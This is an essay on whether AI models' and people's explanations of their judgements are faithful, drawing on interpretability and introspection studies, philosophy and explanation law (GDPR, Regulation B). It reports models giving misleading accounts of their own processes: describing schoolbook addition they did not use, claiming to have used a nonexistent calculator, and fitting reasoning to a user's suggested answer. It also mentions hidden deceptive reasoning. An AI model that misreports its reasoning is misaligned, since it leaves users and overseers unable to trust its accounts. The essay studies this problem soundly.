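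- The other path works with last digits. It has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it described the method schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They traced the answer "95" in the same conversation and found the two paths again.

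The researchers also tested whether the last-digit path affects the model's output. The path is active in some surprising places, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, or 1995 for volume 36. When they replaced the part for "6 plus 9" with the part for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998.

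The mismatch comes from training. Training favours a network that predicts "95" after "36 + 59 =", whatever arithmetic it uses. It also favours a network that predicts how people explain sums in writing, which is mostly by carrying the 1. The training error doesn't depend on whether the explanation matches the activations that produced the sum. A network that described its two paths would have a higher error on these explanations, because hardly anyone adds that way. People who later rate the model's answers can't see the activations either, so they may reward the schoolbook explanation.

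Like the students who explained why they had thought of Tide, the model gave the explanation anyone would expect, but something else had caused its judgement.

Asking a model to reason in writing before it answers is different, because the written steps become part of the text from which it predicts the answer. The steps can therefore influence the answer, but they may still misdescribe how the model reached it. In the same study, Claude found the square root of 0.64 by the steps it wrote down. When asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it could not compute directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none and was apparently guessing. When a user suggested an answer to a problem of this kind, the model chose steps that led to that answer.

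### Asking a model which sentence is better

Judging whether a sentence sounds right is closer to the idiom case than adding is, since fluent speakers do it without stating a rule. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether models can report such judgements. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one small respect, such as "The keys are missing" and "The keys is missing", and measured each model's preference in two ways:

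Direct = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

Meta = log P("1") − log P("2")

The direct measure compares the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. The other compares the probabilities it gives to the answers "1" and "2" when prompted to say which sentence is better English. The researchers averaged the results over both orders of the sentences, and also tried prompts about one sentence at a time.

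A sentence's probability depends on what it says as well as on its grammar, so an odd but grammatical sentence can be very improbable. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) argues that the difference in probability between two sentences does mostly reflect grammar when they convey nearly the same message.

The 21 open models had between 1.5 billion and 405 billion weights. Both measures usually favoured the sentence that people accept, but they often differed on which pairs the model got right. Their agreement was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

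Song and colleagues then tested for privileged access, which is a model's ability to report on itself better than an outside observer with the same behavioural evidence could. They tested whether a model's stated verdicts matched its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model, such as one that differed only in its random starting weights. They used the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed most. The correlations never exceeded 0.25, and the models had no advantage in predicting themselves once the researchers accounted for the similarity between models. A second experiment, which tested judgements about which of two words better continues a text, had the same result.

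Models with at least 70 billion weights were more accurate when asked for a verdict than when the researchers compared probabilities, so the stated verdicts were not simply a poor reading of the probabilities. This may be because the models had learned a lot of explicit grammar. A model might likewise explain "kicked the bucket" from what it has learned about idioms in general, while a different process interprets the phrase in a story. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models might do better, and they did not train any model to report on itself.

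### Four experiments from 2026

Two later studies, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) and *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), did train models and checked whether accurate self-reports followed. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) and *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested existing models by changing the surrounding wording or the models' internal activations.

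| Study | Models | What the model reported | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atkinson and colleagues | Mainly Qwen3-32B | How much weight it gave to five features of a product | Accuracy of the reports rose from 0.25 to 0.83, long after the model had learned to choose well |
| Guo and colleagues | Mainly Qwen3-8B | How its answer would change without a certain cue | Where old and new behaviour differed, reports matched the new behaviour in 63% to 82% of cases |
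| Szeider | GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 | How unpleasant a task was, from 1 to 7 | Ratings fell by 1.17 points after the model used a tool that did nothing |
| Ferrara | Eight open models | Whether someone had altered its activations | No better than chance |

Atkinson and colleagues trained a model to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. For Gregor Samsa, for example, it chose between washing machines that differed in noise, price and three other features. Each character had a hidden weight for each feature, and the better product had the higher weighted total. The weights were random, so the model could not guess them from common sense, and the training data contained only choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighed each feature and compared its answers with the weights that best fitted its choices.

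Early in training, the model's choices already correlated at 0.82 with the hidden weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but never became good at reporting.

The researchers suspect information about preferences has to be available early enough in the network for later parts to put it into words. In the later version of the model, this information was available five or six layers earlier. Training only the first 10 to 20 layers of a smaller model also made its reports more faithful.

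A report can be accurate by luck, so Atkinson and colleagues also asked whether it was "grounded", meaning that the process that made the choice also helped produce the report. In 32 matched pairs of models, those with faithful reports used more similar sets of weights for choosing and reporting (average similarity 0.34, compared with 0.08). The two groups' scores overlapped too much to tell whether an individual model was trustworthy.

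This is good evidence that a model can learn to describe preferences that nobody has described to it. It is not evidence that the model has privileged access to them, because an outsider could also work out the weights from the choices, as the researchers did to check the reports.

Guo and colleagues asked models counterfactual questions. In one task, a multiple-choice question came with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the model had to state how its answer would change without the hint. The researchers trained it on correct answers about its own original behaviour, while discouraging that behaviour from changing:

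total error = error on the explanations + λ × drift from the original behaviour

The behaviour drifted somewhat anyway. The model had learned to describe its old behaviour, but its explanations mostly followed the new behaviour. With λ at zero, the behaviour drifted further and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. When the researchers copied activations between prompts, changes in the answer and changes in the explanation had a correlation of 0.89. This suggests that the model's answers and explanations share much of their processing.

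The model could also explain behaviour it had learned in unrelated training. The researchers taught a model answers to nonsense questions without training it to explain them. It then predicted the effect of removing a hint from those questions with 90.5% accuracy. Guo and colleagues see such results as support for a form of privileged access. The case is stronger than in the washing-machine experiment, because the explanations in the training data described different behaviour. But a twin model with the same training might have changed in the same way and predicted the first model equally well. A comparison like Song's would need such a twin.

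Szeider had models submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, and rate their discomfort each time they used a tool. One tool was described as resetting the model's "internal processing state", but it only returned a message. After using it, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated", with a rating of 5, to "cautiously optimistic", with a rating of 3, though the task was still impossible. A neutral tool for checking the system's status had much less effect. The reset tool's description affected the ratings more than the message it returned, and Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell when they were told to ignore such language.

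Szeider suggests that the models may have written whatever fitted the story, or that the description may have changed something inside them that they then reported correctly, as a sugar pill can really reduce a patient's pain. Either way, anyone who had read the tool's description could have guessed which way the ratings would move, so the result is no evidence of privileged access. The result also concerns reports of a state, whereas a guest who asks about the cake wants a reason. To test reasons in a similar way, a researcher could have the model judge the cake first and then mention that the host's family cares a great deal about manners. If the model now cited manners instead of candles, that remark must have changed the account, because it came too late to affect the judgement.

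Ferrara's experiment separates having information from being able to report it. Earlier work had found that a large model could sometimes detect an idea that a researcher had planted in its activations. Ferrara altered the activations of smaller models, with up to 15 billion weights, and included sham trials with no alteration. The models' answers distinguished real alterations from sham ones with an AUC of about 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5. Yet in two of the models, a simple classifier that read the activations distinguished them with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. A model trained to report such alterations did so almost perfectly, even for new ones. The information was therefore present in the activations, but the models didn't report it without that training. Such alterations never occur in normal use, however, and a model might more easily report an ordinary reason for a judgement.

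### Judging an account by its usefulness

Given the doubts about faithfulness, Herrewijnen and colleagues propose also judging a model's explanations by whether they help someone make a better decision, which they call actionability. For example, a model might set out the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor, or several models could each generate an argument for a different diagnosis. The doctor would treat each explanation as an argument and check it against the patient's symptoms and test results, and it would not matter whether it described how the model reached its own judgement.

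One objection is that a persuasive account of a wrong answer does harm, because it can make the error harder to notice. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves cite studies in which people found models' explanations convincing even when the answers were wrong. An unfaithful account is also useless to someone who needs to predict or repair the model. An engineer who believed Claude's description of how it adds would look for the part that carries the 1, but the researchers found no such part at work.

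The proposal describes usefulness as a complement to faithfulness and concedes that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That concession goes too far, because people can check some arguments without trusting their source. If a model tells a guest to leave the cake alone because the candles are unlit, she can look at the candles and decide whether that is a good reason. She needs a faithful account only if she can't check the reason herself or wants to predict what the model will advise at the next party.

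### Why not the cake?

A faithful answer to "why not the cake?" would give as reasons only the circumstances that made a difference to this model's judgement. It need not mention attention heads or neurons. It might read: "It was mainly because the candles were unlit. I would have said the same if they had been blown out but more friends were coming. The card beside the sandwiches made no difference."

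A faithful explanation would also have to include influences that sound silly. If the model was more cautious about whichever food the prompt mentioned last, it would have to mention that, just as a perfectly self-aware shopper would have admitted choosing stockings because they were on the right. Most people would find that explanation less convincing than one about candles and singing, so rewarding models for explanations that sound sensible is likely to train such admissions out of them.

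The 2026 experiments suggest a way to check an answer like this. A researcher could give the model descriptions of several hundred kitchens, varying the candles, the card, the expected guests and the order in which the food appears, and fit weights to its judgements. The researcher would also ask the model, in separate conversations, how much each circumstance mattered, and compare the weights it reports with the fitted ones. Varying several circumstances at once would also reveal cases where either of two facts was enough. The check would still miss any influence the researcher did not vary.

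A model asked why "he kicked the bucket" means that he died will probably answer that the phrase is an idiom for dying. A model that had ignored the rest of the passage could give the same answer. A more informative answer would include what would have changed the reading, for example that the model would have taken the phrase literally if the man had been carrying a pail. This claim is easy to test and could well be false. In the multilingual test, GPT-5.2 misread most literal uses in Chinese, Japanese and Russian. If it has the same habit in English, the faithful answer would be that it might have read the phrase as an idiom even if he had been carrying a pail.

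## Reasons, track records and the comparison with people

"It is the child's birthday cake" is a good reason to leave the cake alone, even when it comes from a model that has only learned to associate "birthday cake" with "don't touch". A reason counts in favour of a judgement, whereas a cause produces it. The same fact can do both, as when a guest sees the unlit candles and holds back because of them. A guest who leaves the cake only because she is full has the same good reason to leave it, but that reason had no effect on her.

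A judge may settle on a fair outcome and then search earlier cases for one that supports it, as Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) point out in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. Lawyers can assess whether the precedent supports the ruling without knowing what first inclined her towards it.

A reason can also sway people even if it supports nothing. In an experiment the same paper cites, people queueing for a photocopier were more likely to let someone cut in if that person said "because I have to make copies" than if they gave no reason, although everyone in the queue presumably had copies to make.

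### The case for equal treatment

Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. They were thinking mainly of software that helps decide matters such as parole and loans. They support a right to an explanation, but they doubt that it should include a description of the software's internals. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. Human deciders are opaque too, since the reasons they give often fail to describe what produced their decisions.
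2. We accept their decisions anyway if they give good reasons in terms of beliefs and aims.
3. Machines can provide explanations of the same kind.
4. The explanation a decider owes depends on what is at stake, and not on whether the decider is a person or a machine.
5. Machines therefore owe no more than an explanation in terms of beliefs and aims.

The evidence that people are opaque goes beyond Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers. Research on trials has found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly, even when they do their best to be impartial. A judge passing sentence can say how much weight she gave each factor, but not why she chose that weight. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable, even though that view may rest on an impression she cannot explain.

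Support for accepting such reasons comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to explain and predict what something does. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the thing's material make-up. From the design stance, we use what its parts are for, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess computer can assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and so expect one of the best few moves. Predicting the move from the flow of electrons would take far too long.

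More detail can make an explanation worse. Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions*, a later defence of the argument, gives the example of a council that bans tall buildings. Scans of the councillors' brains before the vote would contain far more information than a statement that they wanted to protect local recreational facilities, but the statement would be more useful to a resident who wanted to challenge the ban.

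Explanations of this kind can also expose a machine's bad reasons. In a real case much like Barnes's imaginary one, a network distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Zerilli describes the network as believing that snow indicates a wolf, which people can recognise as a bad reason without seeing the network's weights.

Zerilli and colleagues would require regular independent reviews of parole decisions, whether a board or a program makes them, but much less of a system that recommends films, because less is at stake. They considered the objection that people can be dismissed or punished for bad decisions and machines cannot. They replied that people need those threats because they have motives that can lead them astray, which machines lack.

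Their one exception is that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less biased than people. Their argument against stricter rules therefore weakens as models improve.

### A faulty sensor and an unreadable feature

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard than people.

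An explanation from the intentional stance can leave out a fault in the design. In October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Its software adjusted the aircraft's angle in flight and relied heavily on a single sensor. When the sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the software believed that the nose was too high and acted sensibly on that belief. This explanation leaves out that one broken sensor could produce the false belief and bring down the aircraft, which is what engineers most needed to know.

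Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that people sometimes need explanations of this kind too. If a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily, we should explain the swearing by the disorder, not by an intention to insult. But nobody can yet explain most human decisions by the brain's wiring, whereas engineers can often inspect a program's design. They can also change that design, which makes them responsible for it in a way that nobody is responsible for another person's brain.

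In a later paper, Zerilli agrees that engineers need to understand the design to repair malfunctions, and limits the claim to explanations that help people assess whether a decision was justified. The two sides therefore disagree less about the crash than it first appears, but they still disagree about how transparent algorithms should be by default. Günther and Kasirzadeh think that important algorithmic decisions should be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost, even if human decisions cannot be equally transparent.

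The other situation is what they call a proper black box, a system whose reasons we cannot put into terms of beliefs at all. They imagine a network that looks for dogs in pictures. It has 1,200 inputs, each giving the colour of a pixel, and one feature that strongly affects its answer is:

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

No ordinary belief corresponds to this formula. Perhaps the network would have reported a dog if the second pixel had been blue, but the same change might make no difference in the next picture. Dennett held that the intentional stance applies only where it reliably predicts behaviour, so by his own test it fails here. A second program could produce a simpler explanation, but nobody could check whether that explanation matched the network's real reasons.

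Zerilli would reply that an explanation can be highly simplified as long as it predicts what the system does. Researchers can test this directly for language models by measuring how well other models predict a model's behaviour with and without that model's own explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), the explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and, for the best models, corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The intentional stance therefore works to some extent for these models, but most of the wrong predictions stayed wrong.

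### Similar reasons, different hidden workings

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that machines are as transparent as people, but argues that what remains hidden is more dangerous in machines. Human brains evolved slowly in similar environments, so the hidden part of human thinking is fairly uniform and we have long experience of it. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on very different data for different purposes.

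Hill's extreme example is the worry that an AI system might destroy humanity by pursuing its instructions in some strange way, such as turning everything into paper clips. No human official would do that, however poorly she understood her own motives. A more ordinary worry is that algorithms will find new ways to discriminate that are harder to notice than the familiar ones. If so, plausible explanations would make matters worse by hiding the process that ought to alarm people.

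On this view, the same standard applies to people and AI systems. We should trust any decision-maker to the extent that its hidden processes are stable, uniform and safe, and people currently meet that standard better than AI systems do. If a new kind of human appeared whose thinking was as varied and unfamiliar as that of AI systems, Hill would not trust them with our decisions either.

Hill probably overstates how uniform people are, since guests from different countries may disagree even about a cake. But the objection does weaken the argument for equal treatment, because a model that gives the unlit candles as its reason for refusing a slice may still refuse one after the candles have been blown out.

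Zerilli's reply to worries about hidden motives is also out of date. He wrote that such systems were not sophisticated enough to have deceptive motives, which was reasonable for a program that scores prisoners. But developers of language models now have to look for reasoning that their models do not write down.

### Living up to a reason

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that people's explanations have an advantage missing from the comparison, because someone who gives a reason also commits herself to acting on it. Suppose a manager says that she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she then hires someone with even less, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. To avoid this, she has to make experience count in her later decisions. Her explanation then becomes a better guide to what she will do, even if it was false when she gave it.

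Follow-up studies on choice blindness support this. Participants who had explained why they preferred a photograph they had actually rejected tended to choose it when they later saw the same pair again. In another study, researchers misled people about how they had rated a political statement. Many accepted the false rating and defended it, and the change in their views lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons.

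Peters contrasts this with programs that explain the output of a separate black box. For example, a program for predicting reoffending might rely on ethnicity while the program that explains it cites age, because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. The explaining program can't make the other one start using age, so the explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices. People may still trust it as they would a person's explanation, because they are used to people who try to act on the reasons they give.

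One weakness in this argument is its evidence that people usually live up to the reasons they give. Peters infers this partly from how rarely people accuse each other of inconsistency, but inconsistency is easy to miss. Professionals who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions. Even if the manager keeps her commitment, the rejected applicant still doesn't learn what decided the application, which is what the applicant wants to know. And if the manager's stated reason was bad, living up to it will make her later decisions worse.

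Peters also points out that an expert's hunch may have begun as explicit reasoning. A doctor learns why a symptom matters, applies the lesson until it becomes a habit, and then forgets the reason. Machine learning systems, by contrast, largely find correlations on their own. This difference is smaller for language models, which learn from textbooks and from people's ratings of their answers, but they may still learn the conclusions without the reasons.

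### Models that their own answers influence

A language model can both make a judgement and explain it. Its explanation stays in the conversation as input to its later answers, so it could provide the feedback that Peters found missing.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured such an effect in 22 open models with up to about 73 billion weights. Each model received two yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Armstrong fixed the first answer as "Yes" or "No" and measured how this changed the second:

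κ = ℓ(after "Yes") − ℓ(after "No")

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as answers to the second question. For example, κ is about 1 if the probability of a second "Yes" is 73% after a first "Yes" and 50% after a first "No".

The earlier answer affected the later one, and Armstrong traced the effect to a single direction in each model's activations. Removing that direction left at most 17% of the effect in any model. The models had not chosen the first answers, so the experiment resembles the one with the swapped photographs, in which people later acted as if they had made a choice they had not made.

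But this is weaker than a commitment. A person who commits herself to a reason tries to make her later decisions fit it. In the models, a first "Yes" made "Yes" more likely for some second questions and less likely for others, and in one model, changing only the opening instructions reversed how the circuit used the earlier answer. Armstrong also studied single-word answers, not reasons. The effect disappears when a new conversation begins, unless the software saves the old one, while participants in the political study kept their new views for a week.

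Training could make the link more lasting. *Self-CTRL* (2026) treats a good self-explanation as one that predicts what the model does in other contexts. For instance, a model that says it refuses requests involving discrimination should refuse when a user makes one. Training for this consistency could improve the model's description of itself, or change its behaviour to fit the description. The second effect would be close to what Peters has in mind, although the developer, rather than the model, would enforce the commitment.

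Peters's point therefore still holds for separate explanation programs, but whether it holds for language models is now an empirical question. A researcher could test this by comparing a model's stated reasons with its later judgements about other kitchens, both in the same conversation and in new ones.

### Trusting a record

On another view, neither reasons nor causes matter much if the judge is reliable. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades because they had good evidence that it relieved pain, though nobody yet understood how it worked. They have also used lithium for decades because there is good evidence that it stabilises mood, though its mechanism is still uncertain.

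Convincing explanations have done harm. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they thought this would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. A defender of black-box medicine can conclude that hospitals should test diagnostic programs as carefully as they test drugs, use them only for tasks on which they have passed those tests, and not choose a less accurate program merely because they can follow its reasoning. But a program helps patients only through what doctors do with its answers, so a slightly less accurate one might do more good if doctors could tell when to overrule it.

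Philosophers discuss the same idea using the example of a chick-sexer, who sorts newly hatched chicks into males and females. In the usual version, she is almost always right but has no idea how she does it. She may even think she goes by sight when she goes by smell. Reliabilists hold that she knows which chicks are female, because the process behind her judgements usually gives true answers. Their critics reply that she also needs some reason to trust those judgements. Her record would provide one, since anyone can check the chicks when they have grown, but it would not explain what makes a particular chick female.

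The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent their careers on opposite sides of a similar question. Kahneman studied how intuition goes wrong, and Klein studied how experts use it well. In 2009 Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuitive judgement:

- The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, even if nobody can name them.
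- The judge must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those cues.

Nurses caring for premature babies meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first could not say how. Researchers identified the cues by asking the nurses about particular cases. Some of the cues were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then used the cues to train new nurses. The hospital had good reason to trust the nurses before anyone could explain their judgements, but it needed the explanation to pass the skill on quickly.

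Stock-pickers fail the first condition, because a share price already reflects any useful public information. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician often predicted correctly which patients would develop typhoid, but he was spreading the disease himself by feeling each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between.

Confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers, and he still felt sure after the results showed his assessments were almost worthless.

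The idiom case meets both conditions easily. English speakers use "kicked the bucket" consistently, and during training a model gets feedback on every word it predicts. The cake case is less clear. Customs are fairly regular within a community, but the model learns from what people write and how they rate its answers, and rarely from what happens at the party. The feedback is also lopsided, because people will correct a guest who takes a slice too early, but a guest who wrongly leaves the cake alone may never learn that she could have had some.

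### New conditions and rare disasters

A good track record is evidence about cases like those it covers. Kahneman and Klein give the example of experienced firefighters in a skyscraper whose structure has lost its heat shielding. The firefighters' sense of when a building will collapse comes from other kinds of fire, so it may be wrong here even though they feel as certain as usual.

Acting on a judgement can change the conditions that made it accurate. Zerilli discusses a system which predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover than others. The prediction was accurate because hospitals gave those patients more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the prediction to decide who could safely go home, it would have withdrawn the treatment that made the prediction true. Doctors could not have seen this danger in the system's record, but one who knew that the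 system counted asthma as a good sign would probably have objected.

Rare mistakes are a different difficulty, because a record may be too short to contain any. Suppose that a model has answered 3,000 questions about party food without an error. If its true error rate is *p* and its errors are independent, the probability of such a perfect record is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This probability is still about 5% when *p* is 1 in 1,000, so the record does not rule out an error rate that high. At that rate, ten million questions would produce about 10,000 wrong answers. Most would only deprive someone of a slice of cake, but telling a guest with a nut allergy that an almond cake is safe could kill her. If only 30 of the 3,000 questions involved an allergy, the same calculation shows that the error rate on those could be almost 1 in 10.

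Testers can reduce this uncertainty by including many more allergy questions. A reason can also help in the individual case. If the model's stated reason for calling the cake safe is that it contains no nuts, the guest can check this by asking the host or reading the packet.

### Facts and obligations

Several of these disagreements are about facts that studies could test. Peters and Zerilli disagree about whether people's reasons predict their later decisions better than machines' explanations predict the machines' later decisions. In 2022 Peters knew of no study that had compared the two. Other open questions are whether models' hidden processes are as unstable as Hill fears, and whether a program that did well in one hospital does equally well in another.

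Other disagreements are moral and would remain even if everyone accepted the results. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy. Even if scanners could one day reveal a judge's hidden motives, we might refuse to scan her but still demand the equivalent information from a program. Whether engineers owe the public more because they chose the program's design is also a moral question.

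Zerilli imagines a program that gives a prisoner a high risk score because of his Hispanic heritage and his sibling's conviction for picketing. If both facts improved the program's predictions, someone who cares only about reliability would have no complaint, but the prisoner could reasonably object that nobody should hold his family or ethnicity against him. To make that objection, he has to know what caused his score. If the parole board instead gave him a good reason that played no part in the score, such as the seriousness of his offence, he might accept the decision as fair and see nothing to challenge.

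## What transparency law asks for

The prisoner in Zerilli's example has to know what caused his score before he can object to it, and several laws now give people a right to such information. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes two obstacles to assessing a model's decision. A model is inscrutable if people cannot grasp the rules it applies, and nonintuitive if they can state its rules but cannot see why they make sense. For example, anyone could understand a lender's rule of refusing applicants who fill in the form in capital letters, but few people could say what capital letters have to do with repaying a loan.

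People need an intelligible description of the rules when a model is inscrutable, but when it is nonintuitive they need to know why the rules are what they are. Selbst and Barocas think people can learn this only by asking how the developers built the model. They argue that laws on credit and data protection deal almost entirely with inscrutability. Once people have a description of a rule, they use their intuition to decide whether it is fair, which works badly when the rule is a statistical pattern that defies intuition.

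Almost everyone can see why a guest should leave the birthday cake alone, but nobody can write down the complete rule behind this common-sense judgement. People can therefore recognise a bad judgement about the cake without a description of how the model reached it. However, a company that has to describe the rule will struggle to do so.

### A ten-euro telephone contract

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains the best-known right to such a description. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that software makes on its own and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Under Article 22, a company may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person has the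 right to have a human step in, to give their own view, and to contest the decision.

Lawyers argued for years about whether those words amount to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked the company how it had calculated her score, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

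An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough, but the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce its decision. CK went to another court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert's list included the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information. The second court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

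The Court held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, easy to understand and in plain language. A complex formula alone does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step. The Court reasoned that the right exists to let people contest a decision, and they cannot do that effectively unless they understand the reasons for it. Having a complicated system does not excuse a company from this duty.

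This test requires an explanation to be both faithful and short enough to read, which earlier sections treated separately. The words "actually applied" mean the company must explain how it obtained the score that led to the refusal, so a sensible story about equal weighting fails if the software did something else. The limit on length rules out the most exact descriptions of a neural network.

The Court is less clear about how much a short explanation has to contain. In one paragraph of the English version of the judgment, it requires a description that lets people understand which of their data the software used. The Court's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release is not binding, but its wording fits the rest of the judgment better, since a list of data would not describe any procedure or principle.

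Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret, but the Court did not accept this as a reason to tell CK nothing. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law normally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion.

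### What would have changed the result

The Court suggested that the Austrian court could find an explanation of CK's credit score sufficient if the company told her how far different data about her would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed such explanations for the GDPR in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which the judgment does not cite. They wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change before applying again, without having to understand the model.

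Suppose a lender calculates a score as follows and requires at least 50 points:

score = 2 × (monthly income ÷ €100) + 4 × (years at address) − 12 × (missed payments)

An applicant earns €2,000 a month, has lived at her address for two years and has missed one payment. Her score is 40 + 8 − 12 = 36, so the lender refuses her. If she had not missed the payment, she would have scored 48 and still been refused. But several other changes would have brought her to exactly 50.

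To choose among them, Wachter and colleagues search for an altered application x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here *f* is the model and y′ is the desired result, so the first part is large if the altered application still fails. The number λ sets how much that matters, and the program raises it until the result is close enough to y′. The second part, *d*, measures how far the altered application is from the real one, *x*. One euro is a much smaller change than one year, so they divide each change by how much applicants typically differ on that item. If the typical differences are €500 in income, five years at an address and one missed payment, the distances are:

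| What would have been different | Score | Distance from the real application |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €2,700 | 50 | 700/500 = 1.4 |
| No missed payment and income of €2,100 | 50 | 1/1 + 100/500 = 1.2 |
| Five and a half years at the address | 50 | 3.5/5 = 0.7 |

The nearest alternative is the one in which the applicant has lived at her address longer. This explanation is true and short, and she can check whether the lender recorded her address correctly. But it doesn't help her much if she wants a loan this year, when the income figure would be more useful. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommended giving people several counterfactuals.

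She can't learn from any of the three why her address should matter. People who move often may repay less reliably, or the figure may mainly penalise young people and immigrants. To find out, she would need the information about the model's development that Selbst and Barocas call for.

### Specific reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards is not specific enough. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to disclose the credit score it used and the main factors that lowered that score.

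The official commentary on Regulation B describes ways to identify the principal reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. In the example, the applicant received 40 points for income, 8 for time at her address and −12 for missed payments. If the averages were 44, 14 and −8, she fell short by 4, 6 and 4 points, so the lender would list time at her address first.

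Under the commentary, a lender must disclose the actual reason even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with creditworthiness. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example. The lender does not have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant, and can simply write "length of residence". American law thus requires lenders to report the reason faithfully, but does not require that anyone find it convincing, which is the limitation that Selbst and Barocas describe.

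In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, took the position that a lender could not avoid giving specific reasons by saying its algorithm was too complex. This requirement is easy to apply to a formula with three factors, but much harder to apply when a lender uses a language model to assess a letter in which the applicant explains her missed payment. "The content of your letter" is hardly a specific reason, but the letter is a single input, and there may be no smaller factor within it that the model scored separately.

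### Which change to a sentence is small?

A credit application has only a few fields, most of them numeric, so the distance between two applications can be calculated from the differences in those fields. Searching for the nearest alternative to a sentence requires some other measure of distance, because a sentence has no such fields.

Counting the changed words is the simplest measure, but the count often doesn't match how much the meaning changes. Removing one word turns "I will not hurt him" into "I will hurt him", while "He kicked the bucket" and "My uncle passed away" have no words in common and may report the same death. A program could instead compare the lists of numbers that a language model computes for each sentence, but the *IdioLink* tests showed that such comparisons are unreliable for idioms. Using them would also make the explanation depend on the quirks of a second network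 as well as those of the first.

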